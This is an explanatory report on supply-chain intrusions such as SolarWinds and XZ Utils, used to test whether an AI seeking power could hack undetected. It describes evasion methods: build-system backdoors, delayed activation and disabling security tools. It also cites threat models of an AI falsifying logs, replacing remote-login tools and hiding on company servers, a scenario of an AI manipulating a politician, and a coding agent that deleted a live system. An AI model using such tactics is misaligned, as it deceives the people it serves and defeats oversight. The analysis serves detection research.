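# Long-undetected cyber intrusions through trusted software and built-in tools, and what they imply for spotting AI-led cyberattacks

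## What detecting an intrusion involves, and the claim under test

In a cyber intrusion, someone enters a computer or network without permission and uses that access to steal information, alter it, or interfere with whatever the machines run. Security staff catch many intrusions within hours or days, but others last far longer. In the SolarWinds case of 2019 and 2020, hackers whom the United States government has linked to Russian intelligence reached their victims through a software update the victims trusted. A group code-named Volt Typhoon, which the same government links to China, kept its access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

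Such cases bear on the argument that an AI system seeking power would be easy to spot if it broke into computers but not if it persuaded people. People who worry that an AI system might one day seek power against its operators' wishes usually describe more than one way it could do so, and these are two of the most common. Whether the argument is right depends on what it takes to spot an intrusion, which is more complicated than it sounds.

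### An intrusion from beginning to end

An imaginary water company has office computers, a gateway through which staff log in from home, and separate machines that run the pumps. The pump machines are operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. A lift controller is an everyday example, while the PC at the same building's reception desk is ordinary office IT.

An intruder first has to get into the network, either by sending a deceptive email that leads an employee to type a password into a fake login page, for example, or by exploiting a flaw in a machine that faces the internet. An intruder with a working password can log in through a valid account (a real user's login), and the gateway records a successful login like thousands of others. A defender who checks that record could notice an odd hour or an unfamiliar location. Breaking into the gateway itself may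 leave less evidence, because gateways, routers and firewalls are edge devices (machines at the border of a network), which usually cannot run the security software that monitors an office PC.

An intruder can also reach victims through a supplier they trust, for example by altering a software update before the supplier sends it out. This is called a supply-chain compromise. Similarly, a locksmith's employee who keeps a copy of every key the shop cuts can enter customers' homes, even though the customers were not careless and their locks work. At this stage, the water company's staff see only a routine update from the right sender.

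Next the intruder tries to keep their access through a restart or a changed password. They may add an account, set a program to start on a schedule, or collect more passwords. A defender has more evidence at this stage, such as an account that no manager requested or a PC that contacts the same outside address every few hours. But administrators create accounts every week, and plenty of legitimate software contacts its maker at regular intervals.

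The first machine an intruder enters is seldom the one they want, so they move from machine to machine, finding the valuable systems and acquiring administrator's rights along the way. This stage probably gives a defender the most chances to detect the intrusion, because it takes many steps and a single login can leave a record on both machines. An account may also turn up on computers it has never used before. Many intruders reduce these chances by living off the land, which means using tools already installed on the victim's systems. This leaves little or no foreign software to find, and familiar tools are less likely to look suspicious.

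The intruder's last step is to do what they came for. If that is stealing information, the defender could see an unusual flow of data leaving the network, but copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing stops working. Disruption is much harder to miss. When the pumps halt, the company knows within minutes that something is wrong, although it may not know what. Some intruders delay this step on purpose. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system in order to disrupt it later, for example in a war. Until then, the intruder may do nothing except check now and then that the access still works, so the defender sees no disruption that would prompt a search.

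Dwell time, the usual measure of how long an intrusion stays hidden, is the number of days between the attacker's first access and the first detection. If a neighbour copies your house key on 1 March and you find out on 31 March, the dwell time is 30 days, whether the neighbour came in every night or never. Dwell time therefore doesn't directly measure damage.

### Three ways of detecting

Every detection method depends on telemetry, the records that computers and networks keep of their activity, such as who logged in, which programs ran, and which machines exchanged data. Defenders use these records in three main ways.

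The easiest way to detect an intrusion is to look for traces of intrusions that somebody has already found. Such a trace, called an indicator of compromise, may be the address of a server that attackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file, a short code that anyone can compute from the file's contents. Once one victim publishes an indicator, every other organisation can search for it in minutes and with few mistakes. But the method depends on that earlier victim, so it fails against a new file or a new server. It also has little to match when the intruder uses programs that came with the operating system.

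Flagging unusual behaviour does not require an earlier victim. Software compares an account's or machine's activity with its normal activity and raises an alert when the difference is large. The defender needs a good record of normal activity, and that activity must be fairly steady. If the software built the record while the intruder was already inside, the record includes the intruder's habits as normal. The defender also needs a very low false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose the water company's network produces 50 million harmless events a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000. Somebody then has to decide which of 5,000 false alarms a day to open.

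The remaining way to detect an intrusion is for people to search the records themselves. An analyst starts from a suspicion, for example that someone has stolen an administrator's password, works out what traces this would leave, and looks for them. A good analyst can find things that no rule describes. The search takes skill and time, and the records must still exist. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, an analyst who starts in June cannot see how an intruder got in in January.

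Speed and round-the-clock activity may not be enough to reveal an AI intruder under the second method. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. It draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, and lists 12 observable traces. One is continuous activity at an inhuman pace, which it rates as having low value for detection because it is easy to mimic. The interviewees put more trust in what a system produces, such as work far more thorough than the task required, or great sophistication applied to a trivial goal. These are expert judgements that nobody has validated on a real case, because there is no confirmed case.

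### Recorded, noticed, understood, attributed

"Detecting" an intrusion may refer to any of four events. First, a machine records the activity. Then a person or program notices the record or some effect of the activity. Next, someone understands that the cause is hostile. Finally, someone establishes who did it (attribution). Months can pass between any two of these events, and the sequence can stop at any point.

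A cryptocurrency theft in March 2022 shows the gap between the first two. Thieves took $624 million from the Ronin Network, a payment system attached to an online game, and, as *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* recounts, nobody noticed for six days. A public ledger that anyone could read had recorded the theft from the start, but the operators found out only when a customer tried to withdraw money and could not. They then quickly understood what had happened, because missing funds on that scale have no innocent explanation, and in April the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers.

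People can also notice an intrusion without understanding it. A technician who sees the cursor move by itself on a control-room screen, for example, may suppose that a colleague has logged in from home. People can also mistake an outage with another cause for an attack. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which an AI coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They class this as a system working as designed. Such an outage is impossible to overlook, but in its first hour it looks much the same whether the cause is an accident, a bad decision or an attack.

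Attribution is also a separate matter. A victim can find an intruder, understand the danger and expel them without learning who they were. Defenders might therefore catch and remove an AI system but attribute the intrusion to a criminal gang.

### The claim

The argument is roughly that if an AI system tried to gain power its operators had not given it, hacking would get it noticed, while persuasion would blend into ordinary discourse. To hack, it would have to do things that no honest user does, on machines that keep records, and security professionals look for exactly such things. Persuasion would involve giving advice and making arguments, which people use AI for anyway. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to worry less about hacking and to spend more effort watching for manipulation.

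The claim concerns an AI system that works against human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this active loss of control and distinguishes it from passive loss of control, in which people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. The two can be hard to tell apart in cases of persuasion, because a system seeking influence may only need to be useful and wait for people to rely on it.

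*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, an essay about AI advisers in government, gives the most concrete example of the persuasion half of the argument. An AI system wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser, so it tells the politician that the adviser is disloyal. Over a month, supporting evidence arrives from a think-tank report, constituents' emails and the chief of staff, and much of it traces back to the same AI. The AI makes the false claim in the same helpful tone it used for a great deal of advice that turned out to be right, and the politician has no particular reason to check this one. The scenario assumes very capable systems and no countermeasures.

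There is less present-day evidence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report found little evidence that AI-generated content is manipulating people at scale, but also that such content is difficult to detect in practice. That difficulty makes the scarcity of evidence less reassuring.

Journalists have drawn a similar contrast about people who use AI as a tool. The Debrief's *"Malicious AI Swarms" Could Hijack Democracy* describes groups of AI-run personas that infiltrate online communities as more insidious than "traditional cyberattacks". SciTechDaily explains that these personas are hard to recognise because each can write in its own style, refer to the community's norms and answer objections quickly. Neither article examines how well traditional cyberattacks hide, so the cyber half of the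 contrast is unsupported.

Not everyone ranks the two routes this way. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's nearly opposite view, that societies notice strange happenings and push back, whereas a computer is fine one minute and hacked the next. The piece disputes this because ambitious humans have taken over whole countries with the help of persuasion, and an AI system could do it through human proxies. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes how an AI could hide either route. AI systems might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or they might exploit security holes in a company's servers and use the machines for their own ends while appearing to work hard for the company.

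Detection also depends on who is looking. The water company's staff can read its telemetry, but outsiders cannot. Bollinger and colleagues rated the feasibility of spotting unexpected connections, or an AI system copying itself across infrastructure, as low for outside observers and high for those with a regulator's access. They rated collecting transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour as highly feasible. Some manipulation may therefore be easier for outsiders to find than some hacking, but only if a user recognises it and posts the transcript.

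As it stands the claim is too loose to test, because "noticed" could refer to any of the four events above and to any moment. It separates into three versions:

1. Intrusions are noticed before harm is done.
2. Intrusions leave evidence that can be found later.
3. Intrusions, once found, are clearly recognisable as hostile.

The first is the most useful if true, since it leaves time to act. Dwell time alone cannot show whether it is true, because defenders may catch one intruder after 200 days with nothing stolen and another after two hours with everything stolen. The sample is also limited to intrusions that somebody eventually found. Finally, detecting an intrusion "before" harm is only possible if the harm has a starting point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control over AI will emerge gradually, with models exerting influence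 across social and economic life, in which case there may be no clear moment when the harm begins.

The second version is weaker. It requires only that investigators can work out afterwards what happened, even if the intruder succeeds. That helps any later victim, but it is worth much less if the first success cannot be undone. It also depends on accurate records having been made and kept. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano (2023) described how an AI system trained to get good evaluations might learn to falsify them. It could change how a machine collects its logs, so that the outcome looks better in retrospect, or replace the program administrators use to log in remotely, so that anyone investigating from a distance would struggle to see what had happened. Christiano presented these as possibilities and thought it unclear whether training would encourage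 or discourage such behaviour.

The third version concerns the step from noticing activity to understanding it. This step is easy when the intruder leaves malicious software behind, because the software is itself evidence of intent. When the intruder uses a valid account and the company's own tools, the investigator has to infer intent from a pattern of actions, each of which an administrator might have taken for a good reason. Persuasion poses the same problem. A reader with a complete log of what an AI system wrote to the politician might still be unable to tell bad advice from manipulation.

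## A poisoned software update: SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells tools for managing computer networks. Its Orion software runs on a server inside the customer's network and monitors the other machines there. Orion typically does this through accounts with broad administrator rights, so an intruder who controls the Orion server can often reach much of the network. In 2020 hackers added a backdoor (a hidden way in that avoids the normal login) to Orion's updates, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to thousands of customers, including several US federal agencies. Investigators named the backdoor SUNBURST. One victim was FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins, so the case is a demanding test of the claim that intrusions get noticed.

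### From first access to disclosure

SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019 in a timeline it published in January 2021. In October 2019, the intruders made a harmless change to an Orion release. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021), FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, called this a dry run to confirm that the intruders' code would reach the finished product. The change shipped without anyone noticing it. The intruders spent the next few months preparing the real backdoor and began inserting it on 20 February 2020.

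Customers received the backdoor in updates released between March and June. In June the intruders, still undetected, removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. This left less for the company to find, but the copies already installed at customers remained. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its findings the next day.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, reports that the intruders had stolen logins and had access to the company's email and software development systems for at least nine months before the October test. That puts them inside by about January 2019, earlier than the September date. SolarWinds could not establish exactly when or how they got in, but thought the most likely routes were a zero-day (a flaw exploited before its maker has released a fix) in another company's product, password guessing, or a deceptive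 message to an employee.

The length of the operation therefore depends on where the count starts:

| Starting point | Time until disclosure on 13 December 2020 |
|---|---|
| Intruders inside SolarWinds, on the revised timeline (about January 2019) | about 23 months |
| Earliest suspicious activity, on the first timeline (September 2019) | about 15 months |
| First insertion of the backdoor into Orion (20 February 2020) | 297 days |
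| SolarWinds' signature on an infected file that FireEye analysed (24 March 2020) | 264 days |

None of these figures is exactly a dwell time, because FireEye noticed something was wrong in November, some weeks before anyone told the public. The 297-day figure measures how long the backdoor stayed secret, though at most customers nobody ever used it.

### Why the defences let it through

The infected updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. A software maker signs a file with a secret key, and the customer's computer checks that the file came from that maker and has not been changed since it was signed. The infected updates passed this check because SolarWinds itself had signed them, after the malicious code was added.

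The intruders added their backdoor before SolarWinds signed the software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and an automated build process turns it into the finished program. The intruders planted a tool, later named SUNSPOT, in the build system, and it added the backdoor while the system was assembling Orion. They left the stored source code alone, so a programmer who reread every line of it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds's usual signature showed that nobody had altered the program after signing, but it couldn't rule out tampering during the build.

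So a valid signature is good evidence of who released a program, but it does little to show that the program is safe. A better check has to happen before the program is signed. SolarWinds said in May 2021 that it was building its software in three separate environments, with separate logins, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to escape notice. Customers cannot easily run this check because they receive only the finished program.

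Customers also had a good reason to install the update. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* describes it as looking like any other release, promising bug fixes and better performance. Security professionals tell people to install such updates promptly, and Senator Marco Rubio, the Senate committee's vice chairman, thought the most insidious part of the operation was that it exploited this advice.

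Once installed, the backdoor did nothing for almost two weeks. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes a random delay of 12 to 14 days. Mandia, who put the delay at 11 days, told the senators it was meant to keep an administrator who spotted the first strange connection from associating it with an update installed so long before. A customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would also have seen Orion working normally.

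The program then ran a series of checks before contacting anyone. It stopped if the network's name matched one on a short list. Eckels and colleagues suspect the list referred to SolarWinds' own internal networks, where the company's engineers might have noticed the program. If certain analysis tools were running, it paused and tried again later. It also changed the settings of some security services so they would not start after the next reboot. According to Mandia, the checks covered nearly 50 products. A security service that fails to start is a clue to an intrusion, but such services also fail for ordinary reasons.

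The backdoor disguised its messages as traffic from the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds protocol, and stored the information it collected in Orion's own settings files. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) adds that the intruders mostly used internet addresses in the victim's own country and gave their machines names copied from the victim's network. An analyst in Ohio might have seen an Orion server sending what looked like Orion data, and later what looked like an employee logging in from an American address.

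The intruders also made it hard for one victim's discovery to help another. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told the senators that the intruders used different internet addresses to control each victim, so an address found on one network was little help in detecting the intrusion on others. When FireEye found the addresses behind its own breach, it asked partners, including Microsoft and US intelligence agencies, whether they had seen those addresses before, and none had.

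### Thousands of recipients, about 100 victims

In December 2020, KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported, citing a SolarWinds filing, that roughly 33,000 customers used Orion and fewer than 18,000 might have installed a version with the backdoor. Many news reports then treated 18,000 as the number of organisations hacked. SolarWinds later objected that the figure counted downloads. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders.

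The intruders chose which of the remaining customers to pursue. The backdoor's first messages included the name of the victim's network, and the reply could leave the backdoor waiting, activate it or switch it off permanently. SolarWinds examined a sample of the records that such messages leave in the internet's address system. It estimated that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the intruders, which is less than 1 in 180 of the customers that might have downloaded the update. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also notes that the intruders did not pursue every organisation that had the backdoor.

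Official counts of follow-on intrusions, meaning hands-on activity inside a victim's network after the first foothold, are close to this estimate. In February 2021 Mandia said that Microsoft had identified about 60 victim organisations and that the government knew of about 100. Fortune's *SolarWinds hackers access high level Homeland Security emails* (2021) reports that the victims included at least nine federal agencies. Claims Journal (2023) names the Departments of State, Treasury, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy. The Justice Department was also a victim, and the intruders got into about 3% of its Microsoft Office 365 email accounts, according to Fortune's *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack* (2021).

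The count of 100 probably includes victims who weren't breached through the poisoned update. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, cited a newspaper report that as many as 30% of the victims had no connection with SolarWinds' software. Mandia said the other route his company saw most often was trying passwords leaked in earlier breaches. SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100 is compatible with the higher count because it covers only the company's own customers.

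Choosing so few targets also helped the operation stay secret, since each additional victim would have given another security team a chance to notice it. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training company, guessed in the KrebsOnSecurity article that the intruders had scored each target on its value and the skill of its defenders. His guess fits the permanent off switch, which let the intruders disable a copy they didn't need before anyone examined it. It also fits Mandia's view that the group cared more about staying hidden than about completing its mission.

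At the organisations they did pursue, the intruders soon had little need of the backdoor. Mandia said they first went after the credentials that staff used to log in. FireEye found that they preferred these valid accounts to malicious software and routinely removed their backdoors once they could log in like employees. According to Kurtz, they could also forge the credentials that a cloud service accepts as proof of an earlier login, which let them avoid the extra check that many companies require on top of a password. Security researchers had documented that technique in 2017. The pandemic also made logins from outside the office even less remarkable than usual.

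### How FireEye found it

FireEye's discovery began in the autumn of 2020 with a routine notification that an employee had registered a second device for access to the corporate network, according to Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain*. When the security team asked the employee about it, he said he hadn't registered the device. Someone else had got past the company's two-factor authentication and registered it on his account.

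Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports, from Mandia's testimony, that the intruders had by then spent several months in the company's network. They were seldom active. They might spend three hours on the systems one day, leave for a week and then return for a couple of hours. On most days, software that looks for unusual behaviour had little activity to examine. The notification was of a kind that a company with thousands of employees probably sees often, and it was useful because somebody asked the employee about it.

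FireEye knew from the answer that it had an intruder, but not how the intruder had got in. Almost 100 people worked on that question, most of them with around 10,000 hours of experience in such investigations. They followed every lead until the only one left was a SolarWinds server, which held the earliest evidence of the break-in. Mandia called the SolarWinds update "the last place you'd look for an intrusion". It contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them programs. The analysts converted the programs into more than a million lines of low-level instructions and searched those until they found the backdoor.

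Few organisations could do this. A smaller company that received the same notification might have removed the strange device, changed the employee's password and closed the case. It would have correctly detected an intruder but left the backdoor on its Orion server. Even FireEye found the cause too late to stop the intruders from stealing about 300 of the tools it uses to test its clients' security.

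FireEye disclosed its own breach on 8 December and the poisoned update on 13 December. Warner pointed out that no rule required the company to report the breach. He wondered whether the country would still be unaware of the operation if FireEye had not found the intruders and chosen to report them. Rubio thought the operation might otherwise have continued unhindered.

After the disclosure, defenders elsewhere needed only days for work that had taken FireEye weeks. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products immediately. The intruders used separate addresses for the later stages, but every copy of the backdoor made its first contact through the same internet domain, so organisations with adequate records could search them for that domain. Microsoft took control of the domain on 14 December, and by the next day several companies working together had made it return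 an address that triggered the backdoor's built-in off switch. This did not stop intruders who were already using other ways in, and CISA expected removing them to be highly complex.

Attribution took longer than disabling the backdoor, which did not require knowing who was behind it. FireEye first tracked the intruders as a new group, UNC2452, and only in May 2022 merged that label with APT29, a group others had already linked to Russian intelligence. At the February 2021 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency. Kurtz said CrowdStrike could not corroborate a Russian origin but had nothing to suggest it was wrong. Russia denied any role.

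### What others had seen before December

At least one other security company had already dealt with the same intruders. Volexity, which called them Dark Halo, removed them from an organisation's network, but they came back. Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers' capabilities include bypassing MFA* reports that the second time, they exploited a flaw in the organisation's email server and bypassed multi-factor authentication (MFA) to read a user's mail. They returned a third time in June and July 2020, through Orion. According to Volexity, the intruders had wiped logs and removed evidence of their commands, which made the case hard to reconstruct.

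Volexity was therefore dealing with the intruders behind the poisoned update, at one of its victims, about five months before FireEye's disclosure. It publicly connected the incidents to SolarWinds only after that disclosure. *Continuous Eruption* (2020), an analysis by the internet intelligence company DomainTools, also cites Volexity's finding that in several incidents the group had gone undetected for several years. The 297 days thus cover one method used by a group that was probably active long before.

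The Justice Department also had a chance to catch the intrusion. Claims Journal, reporting on the fraud case that US regulators brought against SolarWinds in 2023, says that customers including a federal agency had alerted the company to malicious activity involving its flagship software. That agency was part of the Justice Department, and it raised the problem in June 2020. According to a later department statement, its technology office learned on 24 December of "previously unknown malicious activity" in its email system. That phrase may be accurate for the email accounts, but the department had reported trouble with the same software six months earlier.

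SolarWinds said it reviewed old support requests in January 2021 and found two that it believed might be related to the backdoor. The first was probably the Justice Department's. SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security companies had investigated suspicious activity connected with the compromised product, but they did not determine the cause or find the backdoor. The second request came in November, and its cause was not determined either.

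DomainTools notes that researchers at another security company, ReversingLabs, found an even earlier clue, signs of tampering in a version of Orion from October 2019. These were presumably left from the dry run. Customers had been able to download that version for more than a year, but the researchers examined it only after FireEye gave them a reason to.

In November 2019 a security researcher, Vinoth Kumar, told SolarWinds that a simple password for its download site was publicly visible. This was a serious weakness, but the warning is less relevant than it looks because the intruders put the backdoor into Orion through the build system, before the updates reached any download site.

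These clues went unconnected for several reasons. Volexity knew about a persistent intruder and the Justice Department knew about a badly behaved program, but neither observation implied that SolarWinds was sending a backdoor to thousands of customers. Brad Smith complained to the Senate committee that information about attacks is scattered across separate companies and parts of government, and that only the attacker knew everything that had happened. Mandia wanted a way to share such information confidentially and early, because companies that wait until they understand a breach may share what they know three to five months too late.

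SolarWinds was best placed to compare the complaints because customers brought them there, but it had only two, months apart. The company says it investigated various vulnerabilities in Orion during this time, as it regularly does. A vulnerability is normally a mistake in the source code, and the source code contained no trace of the backdoor. Engineers could have searched it thoroughly for the cause of a customer's problem and found nothing.

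### Nearly invisible, or seen and not understood?

Most of the witnesses at the Senate hearing described the operation as almost impossible to detect. Mandia called it "exceptionally hard to detect", and Brad Smith said Microsoft's engineers estimated that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on it. Warner added that the government's own multibillion-dollar defences had missed it. These statements deserve some caution because SolarWinds had distributed the backdoor, FireEye had let the intruders in for months, and Microsoft's customers had lost email, all of which is easier to excuse if the adversary was brilliant. Kurtz (2021), in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats*, described the campaign in more measured terms, as a combination of techniques that CrowdStrike had seen adversaries use for years.

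Senator Ron Wyden disputed the idea that the intruders were unstoppable. Orion can run without an internet connection, and he said the Internal Revenue Service had also installed it, but on a server that had no connection, so the backdoor could not contact the intruders.

Wyden's example shows that a well-known precaution would have prevented much of the harm. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the tax agency apparently didn't notice the backdoor either. A firewall might have both prevented harm and helped detection, since it can record the connections it blocks. An Orion server that kept trying to reach an unfamiliar address would have been worth investigating.

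Defenders could also have noticed the later stages in other ways. FireEye suggested looking for a single machine that logs in to many others with many different accounts, which it described as relatively uncommon in normal business. It also recommended checking for accounts in use from two places too far apart for one person to travel between. DomainTools noted that an Orion server should not normally start logins to employees' computers. Both companies gave this advice already knowing what the intruders had done. Neither reported how many false alarms such rules would raise in an ordinary network, so it is hard to say how many victims could realistically have caught the intruders this way.

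The "nearly invisible" reading fits the backdoor, and the "seen but not understood" reading fits what the intruders did next. Thousands of organisations had the infected update for months, but as far as the public record shows, nobody found the backdoor by inspecting the update until FireEye had ruled out everything else. The intruders' hands-on activity was less well hidden, and at least three organisations (Volexity's client, the Justice Department and FireEye) noticed something wrong in 2020. Others may have too, since a company that saw something odd and explained it away would have had nothing to report.

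The first of those observations came about six months before anyone understood the operation. In that time the intruders could go on reading email and stealing files, so the case counts heavily against the idea that defenders notice intrusions before harm is done. It better supports the idea that intrusions leave evidence for later. Investigators recovered the backdoor, the tool that inserted it and most of the timeline, although SolarWinds could not tell how the intruders first got in or what was in some of the files they had moved. The backdoor was clearly hostile once analysts had its code. Before then, the evidence at FireEye was a second device on an employee's account, and the employee was the first person who could say it was hostile.

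## Other supply-chain compromises: found in hours, months or years

The SolarWinds backdoor went undetected for 297 days. Other supply-chain compromises have been found within an hour, and at least one went undetected for almost a year and a half. The table lists six cases from slowest to fastest detection. Detection time runs from when victims could first receive the tampered software to when somebody recognised it as malicious and reported it.

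| Case | Route in | Time to discovery | Who found it, and by what sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_Trader, a futures-trading program, and 3CX, a phone app (2021 to 2023) | Tampered installer on X_Trader's official website, then 3CX's build servers | About 17 months for X_Trader, under a month for 3CX | Security companies flagged the 3CX app, and investigators traced that break-in back to X_Trader |
| Notepad++, a text editor (2025) | Update traffic hijacked at the company hosting its website | 4 to 6 months | A researcher who connected break-ins at three organisations |
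| XZ Utils, a file-compression package (2024) | A trusted contributor | About 5 weeks | A developer puzzled by slow logins |
| CCleaner, a PC clean-up tool (2017) | Program altered during the build | 4 weeks | A security company whose product had blocked a file at a customer |
| LiteLLM, a package for connecting software to AI models (March 2026) | Stolen publishing credentials | 79 minutes | An engineer whose machine crashed |
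| Axios, a package that programs use to fetch data from the web (March 2026) | A maintainer tricked into installing malware | About 40 minutes | Monitoring tools that flagged unusual connections, and users |

In the slowest case, one supply-chain compromise led to another. According to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, Trading Technologies retired X_Trader in April 2020 but left it on its website. In November 2021 North Korean hackers signed tampered versions with the company's certificate, and 97 people downloaded the program over the next nine months. One of them, a 3CX employee, installed it on a personal computer. The hackers stole the employee's work login, reached the servers where 3CX builds its phone app, and added a backdoor there. Customers began downloading the tampered app in March 2023, and several security companies published warnings on 29 March.

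Cybersecurity Dive reported that Trading Technologies learned of the X_Trader compromise only on 11 April, when the security company Mandiant told it. Much earlier, in February 2022, Google researchers had revealed that hackers had compromised Trading Technologies' website to infect its visitors, but they evidently didn't know that the site was also offering a tampered program.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free software that most versions of the Linux operating system include. A backdoor in it could have given intruders access to an enormous number of servers, because the remote-login program on many systems loads part of XZ Utils.

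Someone using the name Jia Tan spent nearly two years contributing to XZ Utils, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. This built trust, and Jia Tan eventually gained the right to change the project's code directly. A version with a backdoor came out in late February 2024, and a second on 9 March.

On 29 March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, described the backdoor in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He explained that most of it was in the project's public code, disguised as sample files for testing. A compression program needs such samples, some of them deliberately damaged, and they look like gibberish to a human reader. The instruction that unpacked the disguised files was only in the release archives, the packaged copies from which Linux distributions build their own versions, so someone reading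 the public code would not have seen it.

The backdoor installed itself only when someone was building a package for certain common types of Linux, and it stayed inactive if it detected some of the tools programmers use to examine running software. Freund thought the first restriction was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, were using a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. When he timed a failed login, it took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The backdoor used the extra half second to search the computer's memory for the function it was designed to replace. Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's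 copy, and then found that the tampering was in the project's own releases.

Others had also seen the memory errors. Jia Tan made changes in the second version to stop them and discussed these "fixes" on public mailing lists. To anyone following the project in early March, the discussions would have looked like a maintainer responding helpfully to bug reports. Freund considered whether someone might have hacked Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because of the discussions.

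Luck probably played a part in the discovery. A faster backdoor would not have delayed logins by half a second, and many developers would have ignored the delay. But the memory errors were a second clue, and more reports would probably have followed as the software spread. Freund found the backdoor while most distributions that had adopted it were still using it only in pre-release versions. XZ Utils therefore fits the strongest version of the claim under test, which predicts that somebody will notice an intrusion before it does much harm. However, the two years of deception before the backdoor went unnoticed, and we can't know how many other projects, if any, contain a faster backdoor written by a similar contributor.

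Deceiving a maintainer can also take much less time, as in the Axios case, where it took about two weeks. According to the lead maintainer's account, reproduced in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attackers posed as the founder of a real company. They invited the maintainer to a Slack chat workspace with the company's branding and profiles of its supposed staff, and then to a video meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. During the meeting, a message said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed what appeared to be the update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and of the account for publishing Axios.

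Both attacks combined hacking with persuasion, and the two are hard to separate sharply. The malicious code eventually exposed the attacks, but only after the persuasion had worked.

### What separates fast discovery from slow

As with SolarWinds, attackers are harder to notice when they have few victims. Figures from the March attack on LiteLLM give a rough idea of the size of this effect. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public site for Python software packages, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times and sent 13 reports, or about one report for every 9,000 downloads. At that rate, X_Trader's 97 downloads would have had roughly a 1% chance of producing even one report. The comparison is crude, because automated systems probably made many of the LiteLLM downloads and nobody was watching them.

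The Notepad++ attackers also targeted few users. They broke into the company that hosted the editor's website and redirected update requests from selected users to their own servers. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identified about a dozen targeted machines, in Vietnam, El Salvador, Australia and the Philippines. Everyone else received the genuine update, so a researcher inspecting a downloaded copy of Notepad++ would have found nothing wrong. The attackers also changed their methods about once a month. Kaspersky warned that organisations searching only for the published traces from October could have missed infections from July to September.

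Kaspersky's products blocked the attacks it saw as they happened, but recognising that an update system was sending out the malicious files took until early December. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* recounts that the researcher Kevin Beaumont said then that he knew of three organisations whose break-ins had started with Notepad++. The attackers had already lost part of their access by chance on 2 September, when routine maintenance updated the server, according to the hosting company's statement, which CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces. They still had stolen credentials for internal services, which could have let them continue redirecting traffic until 2 December.

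CCleaner shows that malware can reach many victims without being discovered quickly. The tampered version was released on 15 August 2017 and reached 2.27 million users, according to Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident*. Avast had bought CCleaner's maker, Piriform, a month earlier. The security company Morphisec, whose product had blocked the file at a customer in Singapore, told Avast about it on 12 September. Morphisec had first seen the malware on 20 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Avast Reveals More Details About CCleaner Malware Incident*, so the first sign came within five days of the release, but the warning took another 23 days to reach the company that could fix the program.

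Visible side effects can make up for much of this. LiteLLM's attackers made a programming mistake that caused their malware to start a new copy of itself every time Python started. Each copy started Python again, until the machine ran out of resources. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how this crashed an engineer's computer and led the company to the malicious file. As with XZ Utils, better programming by the attackers might have delayed the discovery.

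Code that anyone can inspect mainly helps people understand a symptom they have already noticed. Freund could trace a half-second delay from the login program to a compression package because the code for both was public. By contrast, Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a 3CX customer whose security software had correctly blocked the phone app. The customer took the block for a fault and complained, "You demolished my call center." Palo Alto Networks sells that security software and tells the story to its own advantage. Open code does not help much with noticing an attack if nobody reads the relevant part, and the XZ Utils backdoor was in the parts people were least likely to read.

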